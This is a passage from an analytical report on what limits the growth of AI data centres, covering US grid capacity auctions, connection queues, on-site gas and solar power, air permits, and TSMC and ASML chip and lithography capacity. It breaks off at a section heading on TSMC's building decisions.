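PJM simulated the July 2026 auction without the price cap, using the same offers. The price rose to about $555 in most of the region, which brought in only 77 more megawatts at an extra cost of $13.3 billion. That is a good argument for the cap in the short run, when there is almost no more capacity to buy. However, PJM acknowledges that a cap can reduce investment, and the simulation could not include plants that companies might have offered if they had expected higher prices.

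Higher capacity prices would hardly discourage AI developers. At $325 per megawatt-day, a gigawatt of capacity costs about $119 million a year, and at $555 about $200 million. Even the higher amount would be only 2 per cent of revenue for a one-gigawatt data centre that takes in $10 billion a year. The connection queue therefore rations power among data centres much more than price does.

PJM now plans a separate purchase to fill the gap, starting in March 2027. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), it would offer contracts of up to 15 years at an average of up to $555 per megawatt-day and charge the cost to the areas where large customers are growing. A long contract should matter more to a builder than a high price for a single year. But Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, reports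 that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimate the purchase could shrink from 6,800 megawatts to as little as 630, because utilities have lowered their forecasts for large customers. Building a factory based on the larger figure would therefore be risky.

### Whether America lacks electricity or the means to deliver it

Works in Progress attributes the problem to delivering electricity rather than a lack of it. CSIS, however, argued in 2025 that the United States had effectively no spare capacity. Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish between the energy plants can generate over a year, the capacity they can provide at the peak hour, and the wires that reach a particular site.

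American power plants could generate much more electricity over a year than they do. A data centre that draws one gigawatt around the clock uses 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 0.2 per cent of what the plants generated in 2025. The unused capacity includes solar panels at night, but also many gas plants that could burn more fuel. In Texas, 42 per cent of capacity sat idle half the time in 2024.

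CSIS has the stronger case about supply at the peak hour. Rated capacity in the United States has grown by 172 gigawatts since 2010, but much of the growth was wind and solar, while coal plants closed. After adjusting for what each plant can provide when supply is tightest, CSIS found that total capacity had stagnated and may have fallen. PJM's auctions support this finding, since PJM bought almost all the capacity offered and still fell short. If the lower forecasts are right, the shortage will be much smaller than it looked in July, but PJM will still have little spare capacity. Demand elsewhere is also catching up. NERC, which monitors the grid's reliability, expects summer peak demand in North America to grow by 224 gigawatts in ten years, 69 per cent more than it forecast a year earlier.

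Works in Progress counters that slow connections cause the shortage of plants. It calculates that PJM's July 2024 auction would have cost 63 per cent less if 30 per cent of the renewable projects waiting for five years or more had been connected. This is a fair point about the past, though some of those projects would have failed for other reasons. Faster connection studies help less with the present shortage. PJM notes in its *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* that its reforms are clearing administrative bottlenecks but cannot remove the time needed for permits and construction.

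Power lines are a separate, local problem. Congested lines and similar inefficiencies cost American electricity customers $11.5 billion in 2023, according to Works in Progress, because operators had to run expensive plants near customers when cheaper plants elsewhere could not deliver their power. PJM's simulations without the price cap suggest that such limits explain only part of its capacity shortage. If weak lines into Virginia were the main cause, capacity there should have been far more expensive than elsewhere, but it was only 2 per cent more expensive in the simulation for 2027/28. In the one for 2028/29, only the Chicago area had a higher price than the rest. These simulations cover limits between large areas, however, and a site can still wait years for its own line or substation.

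So a developer looking for a single site may lack only a grid connection, while PJM as a whole also needs more power plants. This matters for policy because a new line to a data centre doesn't relieve a regional shortage at peak demand unless it also brings in power from a region with some to spare. A data centre that can cut its use for a few hours a year could avoid much of the peak problem.

### New rules for large customers

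In October 2025 the US Department of Energy proposed national rules for connecting large customers, who would pay for all the network upgrades they cause, Utility Dive reported. On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing rules or propose new ones within 60 days. The orders cover faster studies, protection of other customers from the costs, and new services for customers willing to reduce their use. The six operators serve nearly two thirds of US electricity demand, according to CSIS's *Large Load Reform*.

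PJM responded in November with a plan to study large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). In the same month, FERC approved faster studies for the Midwestern operator MISO, affecting applications for about 125 gigawatts of plants and storage (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*).

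How much time these reforms save depends on what else a project is waiting for. Cutting the study from three years to one could bring a solar farm or battery online almost two years sooner. It would not speed up a gas plant whose turbines arrive in five years, because the turbines take longer than the study. A data centre that has already ordered its transformers could save a lot of time, unless it needs a new line.

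The law also limits what FERC and the grid operators can require. PJM wanted to be able to cut power during shortages to large customers that had not brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October, saying it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

Texas can act more freely because its grid is mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction. Senate Bill 6, a state law from June 2025, requires new customers of 75 megawatts or more to pay at least $100,000 for the initial study, show that they control their site, and disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in the state. It also lets the grid operator have their power cut in an emergency. The fee is trivial for a billion-dollar project, but the disclosures should make it easier to tell real requests from duplicates.

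Connection delays extend beyond the United States. The IEA warns in its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 that data centre growth is straining grids, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The IEA also reports that the wave of data centre applications is stretching planning and regulatory systems, and that not all projects will go ahead. Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of power plants, storage and large customers are stuck in connection queues, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency estimates that up to 1,600 gigawatts of these could connect in the near term if operators got more out of existing lines and allowed more flexible connections.

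## On-site generation and other ways to get power sooner

A developer who cannot wait for a grid connection can build a power plant beside the data centre. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) describes how Elon Musk's xAI built a cluster of 100,000 accelerators in four months in 2024, using gas turbines and engines delivered by truck. Many other developers have since turned to on-site power. Some rely on it until their grid connection is ready and then keep the generators as backup, while others plan to stay off the grid permanently.

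### Engines, turbines, fuel cells and solar panels

The table gives Pandey and colleagues' figures for new gas equipment in December 2025, when prices and lead times were rising. The row on converted aircraft engines describes a single large order. The solar figures come from *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026).

| Equipment | Unit size | Delivery time | Cost | Main weakness |
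|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas engines | 3–20 MW | 15–24 months | $1,700–2,000 per kW | Hundreds of units to maintain |
| Small industrial turbines | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months | $1,500–1,800 per kW | Full order books |
| New turbines based on jet engines | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months | $1,700–2,000 per kW | Full order books |
| Converted used aircraft engines | 23–25 MW | Up to 16 months | $1.465 billion for the order | Limited supply of old engines |
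| Fuel cells | 0.3 MW | Weeks to install after delivery | $3,000–4,000 per kW | High price, short life |
| Solar with batteries | Any size | 24 months | 21–61 cents per kWh at two sites | Land, long cloudy spells |

Gas engines work like car engines but can be 14 metres long. They run cooler than turbines, so manufacturers can make them mostly from ordinary iron and steel. Turbine blades need special nickel alloys, and only four Western companies make the blades, for both jet engines and power plants.

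*What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that turbines sold out quickly, with the first free slots now after 2030, and that developers have turned to engines. The engine maker INNIO expects to raise its output from 3.5 gigawatts a year in 2025 to about 10 by 2030, and Caterpillar is nearly tripling its output of large engines from the 2024 level. Engine supply therefore responds to demand better than turbine supply does, though INNIO's plan amounts to only 23 per cent growth a year.

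Running many small generators creates maintenance work. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has more than 500 engines of 4.25 megawatts each. If each engine needs minor servicing every 2,000 hours, staff must service about 40 a week.

Converted aircraft engines avoid the shortage of new turbine parts. FTAI Aviation builds a generator around the core of the CFM56, an engine common on Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s (Pope, 2026, *Retired jet engines find a second life powering AI data centers*). In July 2026 a cloud company placed the $1.465 billion order shown in the table, for delivery in batches through November 2027. But airlines also want old engines. The British dealer AerFin bought three CFM56s to dismantle and found enough good parts to put one back into service.

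Data centres also compete with oilfields for turbines. Dynamis, which packages small turbines as mobile power plants, ordered 76 turbines in 2026, totalling about 1.3 gigawatts, for customers in both industries, according to Power Online's *Dynamis Power Solutions Awards Baker Hughes Major Power Generation Order*.

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it, so they emit little air pollution apart from carbon dioxide. They cost about twice as much as engines, and the cells wear out after five to six years.

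Solar panels need no fuel, but an off-grid solar plant has to keep supplying power through the longest run of cloudy days in the year. Newkirk and colleagues compare two sites with about the same annual sunlight. Electricity costs 21 cents per kilowatt-hour at the dry site in western Colorado and 61 cents at the foggy site in northern California.

### Putting a price on waiting

On-site power usually costs more than grid power. To find out when the time saved is worth the extra cost, Newkirk and colleagues model a data centre with 100,000 H100s that trains AI models and needs about 131 megawatts at its peak. They compare a grid connection, gas turbines with diesel backup, and two versions of solar panels with batteries.

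The two solar systems differ in their wiring. Panels, batteries and chips all work on direct current, but most buildings distribute alternating current, as the grid does. A conventional solar plant therefore converts the power to alternating current and back. An all-direct-current design avoids some of the conversion losses and equipment, which cuts the cost of energy by 18 per cent on average. In West Texas, the energy costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 33.

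Each system has to cover the data centre's full demand in at least 99 per cent of hours. The researchers then calculate a speed-adjusted cost:

speed-adjusted cost = (cost of building and running the power system + value of computing lost while waiting) ÷ electricity delivered

They discount both the money and the electricity by 7 per cent a year, so that later years count for less. They value lost computing at $2.40 per chip for each idle hour, the market price of renting an H100. They reason that an operator who cannot earn that much from a chip should rent it out. At that rate, a year's delay for 100,000 chips costs about $2.1 billion.

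This sum largely determines the result. The study's figures imply that the system delivers about 9 billion discounted kilowatt-hours over its life, so a year's delay adds more than 20 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. In West Texas, solar power at 27 cents can compete with grid power at 6 cents if the solar system starts about a year sooner.

The model assumes that solar takes two years to build, gas about four including the wait for turbines, and a grid connection two and a half to five years, depending on the state. On these assumptions, direct-current solar has the lowest speed-adjusted cost in 85 per cent of US locations, and the grid has the lowest in the other 15 per cent. The places where the grid is cheapest include East Texas and Georgia, where industrial power costs less than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and a connection takes three years, and Maine, which has weak sunshine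 but the fastest connections in the country. Gas is cheapest almost nowhere, partly because places with cheap gas also tend to have cheap grid power.

If gas plants can start after three years, solar's share falls to 55 per cent of locations. Gas accounts for 35 per cent, mostly in cloudy regions such as the upper Midwest, and the grid for 9 per cent.

The study's biggest limitation is that its gas case includes only turbines. Gas engines took 15 to 24 months to deliver and install in late 2025, about as long as solar. If neither is faster, developers would choose the cheaper electricity, and Newkirk and colleagues find that gas is cheaper than solar for large sites in most of the country. This probably explains why most developers order gas equipment even though the study favours solar.

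The value of a chip-hour matters almost as much. In the median location, solar and the grid break even when a chip-hour is worth $1.61. Counting the full rental price of $2.40 as a loss assumes that the chips have already arrived and are sitting idle, but a developer who knows that the power will be late can order them later. A $30,000 chip that lasts five years costs about 68 cents an hour, and subtracting that from the rental price leaves $1.72. At that value, solar would beat the grid in only a little more than half of the country, and in less than half if the cost of servers and networks is subtracted too. Newkirk and colleagues argue that $2.40 is a floor, because leading developers earn more from their chips than the rental price.

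Some of the study's other assumptions favour the grid, and some favour solar. The study leaves out the grid upgrades that a new data centre requires, which makes the grid look cheaper than it is. It estimates grid delays from the queue for power plants, since data on large customers are scarce. For solar, it assumes that developers can get hundreds or thousands of acres without delay and can buy direct-current equipment, some of which is not yet on the market.

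### How quickly a power plant pays for itself

Estimates of what a delay costs vary widely. At a conference in Berlin in October 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion and earns roughly $40 billion a year, so each quarter of delay would lose about $10 billion in revenue (Kerravala, 2026, *Nvidia turns the AI factory into a product*). For each gigawatt of IT capacity, the SemiAnalysis figures mentioned earlier, from Holbrook and colleagues, are up to $100 billion in revenue and about $5 billion for an off-grid power plant.

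| Estimate | Revenue per GW per year | Loss per month of delay | Time to take in $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and colleagues, AI cloud services | $10–12 billion | $0.8–1 billion | 5–6 months |
| Newkirk and colleagues, at $2.40 per chip-hour | About $20 billion | $1.7 billion | 3 months |
| Huang | $40 billion | $3.3 billion | 1.5 months |
| Holbrook and colleagues, selling model output | Up to $100 billion | $8.3 billion | 0.6 months |

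Much of the spread comes from differences in what owners sell. A cloud company rents out machines, while the developer of a leading model can also charge for the model's answers. Huang also had a reason to stress the cost of delay because he was promoting a product that speeds up construction.

All four figures are revenue, but a developer who can postpone buying chips loses only the profit during a delay. Huang's $50 billion, spread over five years, is $10 billion a year. Subtracting that from his $40 billion in annual revenue leaves about $30 billion before running costs, enough to pay for the power plant in two months. Subtracting it from the 2025 cloud revenue would leave almost nothing. The case for paying extra for speed is therefore very strong for a company that sells a popular model, but much weaker for one that only rents out chips.

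### From 75 gigawatts of orders to 3 gigawatts in use

Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of firm orders for on-site power at AI data centres, including about 20 gigawatts from the second quarter of 2026. They expect on-site plants to power about 3 gigawatts of IT capacity in the United States by the end of the year.

The two figures measure different things, because an off-grid site needs more generating capacity than its computers use. The Shackelford County campus has 2.3 gigawatts of engines for 1.4 gigawatts of IT capacity, and the extra covers cooling on hot days and engines that are out of service. At that ratio, 75 gigawatts of generators could support about 46 gigawatts of computing, which is still 15 times what should be running by the end of the year.

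A large gap is normal when orders are growing quickly, but some of the equipment will arrive late or go elsewhere. Turbine orders from failed projects are already being resold. One buyer took over a delivery slot at 16 per cent above the original price, or 46 per cent with all costs included, to get a turbine years sooner.

On-site power may also be too small to close the gap. The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects US data centres to need 97 gigawatts by 2028 and supply to fall 70 gigawatts short, according to *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈* (Liu, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Gas, fuel-cell and nuclear projects at data centres would reduce the shortfall to 33 gigawatts.

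### Air permits and pollution

Under US federal law, the air permit a plant needs depends on how much it could emit if it ran at full power all year. Most simple gas plants that could emit more than 250 tons a year of any one pollutant go through a full review, with air-quality modelling and public comment, which can add years. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a gas plant with good pollution controls reaches 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at about 259 megawatts.

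The limits are stricter where the air is already poor, which is one reason to build in remote places. In Dallas and Houston, the threshold for nitrogen oxides is 25 tons, which the same type of plant would reach at about 26 megawatts.

Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico, a 1.3-gigawatt campus for OpenAI, shows how a permit can hold up a project. The developer applied for two separate turbine plants, each to emit just under 250 tons a year. One could have emitted 521 tons at full power, so the developer offered to limit its operation to keep emissions at 248.9 tons. The state regulator considered that margin too narrow to enforce. The developer lowered both caps to 245 tons, but the plan drew 7,155 public comments and the state agreed to hold a hearing. In April 2026 the developer withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which should emit about 37 tons a year. But in August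 the state's supreme court paused the permit process, and in September it refused to lift the pause.

Other developers look for more lenient states. For its second Memphis data centre, xAI put the power plant just across the border in Mississippi, where it could run turbines as temporary equipment for up to 12 months without an air permit. In March 2026 the state's permit board unanimously approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines.

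Opponents are challenging the temporary exemption in federal court. They also object to eight converted jet engines that xAI has installed in Mississippi, according to *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* in Tom's Hardware. The permits allow 25 per cent more volatile organic compounds, and environmentalists also worry about carbon monoxide. The Southern Environmental Law Center has challenged the approval.

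The main reply is that these plants have state permits and must meet federal standards. A January 2026 federal rule requires strict nitrogen oxide controls on new large turbines that run continuously. The reply is reasonable for permanent plants but weak for turbines that ran for months without a permit.

Filters and catalysts for other pollutants do not remove carbon dioxide. Large gas power plants that also use the turbine's waste heat generate 50 to 80 per cent more electricity from the same gas than simple turbines do. Replacing these large plants with small on-site turbines therefore raises carbon dioxide emissions, unless the turbines are used only until grid power is available. Fuel cells are nearly as efficient as the large plants.

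The Sierra Club, an environmental group, estimates that data-centre expansion could cause more than 460 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions by 2030, Liu reports. If this is an annual figure, it looks high. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects data centres to use up to 11.8 per cent of US electricity in 2030, or about 590 billion kilowatt-hours if the country uses 5,000 billion. Even if simple gas turbines supplied all of it, emitting roughly half a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the total would be about 300 million tonnes. Emissions would approach the Sierra Club's figure only if coal supplied a large share of the electricity.

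### Pipelines, money, labour and reliability

A gas plant also needs a pipeline with spare capacity. Project Jupiter's pipeline was due in August 2026, but the builder had no approved route by then. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and the full supply in mid-2028. In September, according to Liu, Oracle told the developer that it would delay payments if the project missed its 2028 start. Pipelines are easier to build within Texas, where developers deal mainly with one state agency.

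A developer may need a loan to pay the deposits on equipment for an on-site power plant. But lenders want to see a long contract with a customer, the customer wants a credible schedule, and the developer can't offer one until it has paid the deposits. Rich companies such as xAI can pay for the plant themselves. Others hire specialists such as VoltaGrid, which own the generators and sell the electricity under long contracts.

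Skilled workers are scarce too. SemiAnalysis estimates that data-centre construction will be short of 288,000 workers in 2027. Installing engines takes electricians, who are also needed to build the data centre. Large plants that reuse waste heat require boilermakers, and the United States has only about 10,200. Assembling the mechanical and electrical systems in a factory can cut electricians' hours on site by about 85 per cent.

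Reliability is the hardest problem to solve with money alone. The US grid delivers power 99.93 per cent of the time, so the average customer loses it for about six hours a year. To match this, a 200-megawatt site might install 26 engines of 11 megawatts each, or 286 megawatts in total. A large training run's power use can also jump by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which strains turbine shafts. xAI added 150 megawatts of batteries at its first Memphis site to smooth these swings.

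Off-grid solar plants, batteries and fuel cells also may not produce enough current during a short circuit to trip the circuit breakers. An engine or turbine briefly produces five to ten times its normal current, but battery electronics limit the surge to about twice the normal current or less. Developers can fix this by adding spinning machines, which raises the cost. The data-centre company Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials run a small solar-powered site in Nevada with 12 megawatts of panels and used car batteries. It was available 99.2 per cent of the time over seven months, with the grid as backup.

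However, AI training may not need power as reliable as the grid's. Newkirk and colleagues calculate that going from 90 to 99 per cent availability is worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour in extra computing. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent is worth only about a tenth as much, and for solar plants it was not worth the cost in any location they studied.

### Cutting power use at peak hours

A data centre that can briefly cut its power use when demand peaks may not need its own power plant, because grids have spare capacity at other times. *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, estimates that US grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand with their existing power plants if the new customers cut their annual use by 0.25 per cent, in episodes averaging less than two hours. Cuts of 0.5 per cent would make room for 98 gigawatts, and cuts of 1 per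 cent for 126. The study does not model limits on power lines.

Cuts this small would cost far less than a delay. At Huang's $40 billion a year, losing 0.25 per cent of output would cost a one-gigawatt data centre about $100 million a year, while a three-month delay would cost about $10 billion. A data centre with batteries or generators could keep all its chips running through the peak.

The technology works on a small scale. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, software from the startup Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 accelerators by a quarter for three hours, by slowing or pausing jobs that could wait. A company that has promised its users instant replies can delay less of its work than one training a model.

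The harder part is getting an earlier connection in return. The federal orders of June 2026 call for grid operators to offer such terms, and Texas has already approved similar ones. By May 2026 its regulators had allowed two data centres to draw power directly from existing plants if they cut their use or switch to backup when the grid runs short. One, a 760-megawatt site in Freestone County, is beside a 1,099-megawatt gas plant, which must return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes of an order.

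## Logic chips: factories, lithography machines and packaging

AI data centres need accelerators as well as power. Outside China, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processors for nearly all of these accelerators, because Nvidia, Google and AMD design chips but outsource the manufacturing. TSMC buys its most important machines from the Dutch company ASML. In October 2026 both companies reported record quarters and acknowledged that they could not meet demand.

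### From wafer to accelerator

An accelerator begins as a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. Factory machines build circuits on it layer by layer, depositing a thin film, printing a pattern onto it with light and etching away the unwanted parts. The printing step is called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes EUV lithography machines.

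The factory then tests the wafer and cuts it into dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. A wafer has room for about 60 dies of the largest size a machine can print in one exposure, 26 by 33 millimetres.

Advanced packaging joins the processor dies to their memory. TSMC's main method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), places the dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory side by side on a thin layer of wiring, then mounts that layer on a base that connects to the circuit board.

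| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Making the wafer | 3–5 months |
| Testing and cutting | 1–2 weeks |
| Advanced packaging | 1–3 months |
| Final testing and assembly into servers | 1–2 months |

These are rough industry figures, since manufacturers seldom publish their own. They imply that an order takes about half a year or more to become working servers, even when the factory has free capacity.

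Packaging is one of the steps where capacity is shortest. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company's packaging capacity was so short that it limited his customers' growth (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He welcomed Intel's competing method, EMIB-T, because TSMC still sells the wafer when Intel packages the chips. Machines that test finished chips were also scarce.

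TSMC does not publish its packaging output, but its packaging revenue is a rough guide. Packaging made up about 8 per cent of sales in 2024 and slightly over 10 per cent in 2025, and the company expected a share in the low teens for 2026, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Total sales are also growing quickly, so packaging revenue comes to roughly $7 billion in 2024, $12 billion in 2025 and, if the forecast holds, $20 billion in 2026, which is growth of about 70 per cent a year.

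Some of this growth goes into larger packages instead of more of them. TSMC now makes packages with five times the area of the largest die and is developing versions with nine and 14 times its area. A round wafer has space for about a dozen packages of the current size but only four or five of the largest, so TSMC is also developing a method using rectangular panels, which waste less space at the edges. In July, Wei expected the method to need about another year.

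### Conversions, new machines and new factories

TSMC can make more AI chips soonest by increasing output from its existing factories. It is converting machines from its 5-nanometre process to the newer 3-nanometre one, sharing work between factories of different generations, and getting more wafers out of each machine. In January, Wei said these measures were the focus for 2026 and 2027, because TSMC's spending on new capacity in 2026 would add almost no output that year and only a little the next.

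Most of TSMC's extra output has gone to AI. Its revenue from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose from an average of about $18 billion a quarter in 2025 to $32 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Smartphone chip revenue rose from about $9 billion to $10 billion over the same period. This growth in AI has therefore not taken much away from phones, although phone makers may be getting slightly fewer wafers per dollar.

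TSMC can move more of its capacity to AI, but it cannot keep doing so indefinitely. Accelerators made up a share in the high teens of its revenue in 2025. In January the company expected accelerator revenue to grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year until 2029, and total revenue by about 25 per cent a year. If accelerator revenue started at 18 per cent of the total and grew by 57 per cent a year, it would reach about 45 per cent in 2029. After that, the share could double again only if TSMC made almost nothing else, so most further growth would have to come from new capacity.

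Filling a finished building with machines takes a year and a half to two years. The building for TSMC's second Arizona factory was complete by January 2026. Engineers are installing its machines, and volume production should begin in the third quarter of 2027.

Building a new factory takes longer, as TSMC's current 3-nanometre projects show. The production dates come from TSMC's October 2026 earnings call.

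| Factory | Public announcement | Volume production | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan, first addition | April 2026 | First half of 2027 | About 1 year |
| Tainan, second addition | October 2026 | First half of 2028 | About 1.5 years |
| Arizona, second factory | December 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 | About 4.7 years |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second factory | February 2024 | 2028 | 4–5 years |

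The Tainan times are too short to be full lead times. Wei says a factory takes two to three years to build, so TSMC must have begun work there before it announced the projects. TSMC also has land, suppliers and experienced crews in Tainan. In Arizona it had to obtain permits and train a workforce, and it changed the schedule several times. It postponed the opening of its second factory there from 2026 to as late as 2028, then brought it forward again as demand for AI chips grew.

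A factory in a newer location has a realistic lead time of four to five years, while two to three years is possible at an established site. A completely new manufacturing process takes five to seven years to develop and bring to high volume. TSMC's next one, A14, should enter volume production in 2028.

TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction, and over the next few years it plans 13 for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and five or six abroad. It expects its annual capacity for 2-nanometre chips, its newest generation, to more than double in 2027. But 2-nanometre chips made up only 8 per cent of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and capacity for older generations is growing more slowly. In July an analyst recalled a company chart showing combined 3- and 5-nanometre capacity growing by 25 per cent a year from 2022 to 2027. Wei replied only that the figure was now higher.

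### How fast ASML can expand

New factories need lithography machines. In July, ASML said it could make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and planned to increase that capacity by 30 per cent for 2027. A further 30 per cent increase was possible in 2028, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). These increases would bring capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

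By October, ASML was saying that its planned capacity would fall short of demand in both years and that it was investigating a further expansion (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). Some customers were already trying to secure orders for 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*). TSMC had foreseen no bottlenecks in its expansion in July, but in October it described the supply of equipment as tight.

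Chip output depends on how many EUV machines are in use, and because the machines last for many years, a 30 per cent increase in production expands that number more slowly. ASML had delivered roughly 300 by the end of 2025. If it delivers 65, 85 and 110 over the next three years, the total will rise to about 560, or about 23 per cent a year. Orders for new machines depend on how fast chipmakers want to grow, which makes them volatile. When chipmakers want to grow by 20 per cent a year instead of 10, they need about twice as many new machines, and when growth slows again, orders fall sharply.

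ASML can expand as planned in its existing buildings, without new clean rooms, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript and summary of the company's July call. Expanding further depends on suppliers such as the German company Zeiss, which makes the mirrors. Upgrades to machines already in use are quicker, and chipmakers are ordering many of them.

### How much AI hardware one machine supports

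A rough calculation shows how much AI capacity one EUV lithography machine can support each year. Suppose the machine prints 2,000 wafer layers a day and an advanced wafer needs 20 such layers. The machine then supports 100 wafers a day, or about 36,500 a year. If two thirds of the 60 dies on each wafer are usable and an accelerator needs two, a wafer yields 20 accelerators and the machine supports 730,000 a year. At 2 kilowatts each, including their share of the servers, these accelerators would fill about 1.5 gigawatts of IT capacity.

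On these assumptions, the 65 machines ASML planned for 2026 could support about 95 gigawatts of new accelerators a year. For comparison, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that all the AI chips counted by January 2026 needed just over 10 gigawatts.

The true figure is much lower, because accelerators also need memory, ordinary processors and network chips, which partly depend on the same machines. If these chips tripled the EUV work per accelerator and half of the new machines went to AI, the result would be about 16 gigawatts, which is still more than the whole stock at the start of the year.

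So EUV machines limit the growth of the whole chip industry more than the growth of AI. If AI developers keep outbidding other buyers, AI chip production can grow faster than the number of machines for several years by taking manufacturing capacity from phones, PCs and other products.

### More chips or better chips

Chip sales, measured in computing power, have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 took off, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant. If it has, buyers may simply be waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which only recently started shipping. The figures are also uncertain because Epoch AI estimates most sales, using company revenue for Nvidia and AMD.

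Total computing power rises when manufacturers make more chips or each chip gets faster. According to Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, the performance of the leading AI supercomputers in Epoch AI's dataset grew 2.5-fold a year, while the number of chips grew 1.6-fold. Performance per chip must therefore also have grown about 1.6-fold a year. TSMC forecasts accelerator revenue growth in the mid-to-high fifties percent, which is close to the growth in chip numbers, though revenue also depends on the price and size of the chips.

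Some gains in chip speed come from using more silicon, so they do little to relieve factories. Nvidia's B300, which now brings in most of the company's AI revenue, is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. But it contains two large dies and the H100 only one, so each die is only about 15 per cent faster. Most of the improvement therefore came from the second die, which takes up more wafer and packaging capacity. Rubin uses the 3-nanometre process and should get more performance from each die, but its use of that process also helps explain why 3-nanometre wafers are so scarce.

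Forecasts of chip shipments vary widely. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* reports projected shipments of 4.3 million TPUs in 2026 and 10 million in 2027. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* forecasts that shipments of such custom chips from all companies will pass 15 million only in 2028. Both could be right only if Google's growth slowed sharply or other companies sold very few. These forecasts are little help to a chipmaker that has to decide now how much to build for 2028.

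### Queues instead of higher prices

TSMC's prices have risen, but not nearly enough to reduce demand to what it can supply. In January an analyst estimated that its average wafer price had risen around 20 per cent in each of the past two years, partly because customers were buying newer, more expensive types. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, replied that price increases had only covered the rising cost of tools, materials and labour. He attributed the company's improved profit margins mainly to full factories and higher productivity.

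TSMC's revenue grew 36 per cent in 2025. If its average price rose 20 per cent, the quantity it sold rose about 13 per cent, which gives a one-year supply elasticity of roughly 0.7 by the midpoint formula. This probably overstates the response to price considerably. TSMC had decided on most of the new capacity years earlier, and much of the price rise came from the change in the products it sold.

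An additional advanced wafer is worth far more than TSMC charges for it. An advanced wafer costs around $20,000 by common estimates. If it yields 20 accelerators that sell for $30,000 each, its price is about 3 per cent of the $600,000 in sales. If TSMC charged four times as much, each accelerator would cost only $3,000 more to make.

Wei gave two reasons for not raising prices sharply: he doesn't want to drive customers out of the market, and he wants them to trust TSMC. He argued that customers could not survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold increase. That is true of companies that make cheap phones, but Nvidia could almost certainly survive one.

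The argument about trust is more convincing. Customers choose a manufacturing process two to three years before they need the chips, and cannot switch quickly once they have designed a product for it. If TSMC exploited this, customers would have a strong reason to design their next products for Samsung or Intel. Memory makers, whose products are easier to replace with a competitor's, have raised prices much more, and Wei joked that he was jealous of one company's 86 per cent gross margin. TSMC may become less restrained. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that industry sources thought TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more openly in the October call.

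Unless it charges much higher prices, TSMC has to decide who gets the wafers. Wei says the company works with customers to balance the supply of accelerators and ordinary processors. He also insists it does not favour any customer, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*.

Buyers who can't outbid each other try to commit earlier, often by putting down deposits or paying in advance. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic, for example, has committed to more than a million TPUs, buying about 400,000 and renting 600,000. Google started selling complete TPU systems in the second quarter of 2026 and is building up stock, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*. This gives buyers an alternative to Nvidia, but Google and Nvidia compete for much of the same manufacturing capacity.

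An early commitment is worth more to a manufacturer than a high price for one year, because a customer who has paid a deposit shares the loss if demand disappears before the new factory opens.

### Why TSMC builds less than its customers ask for

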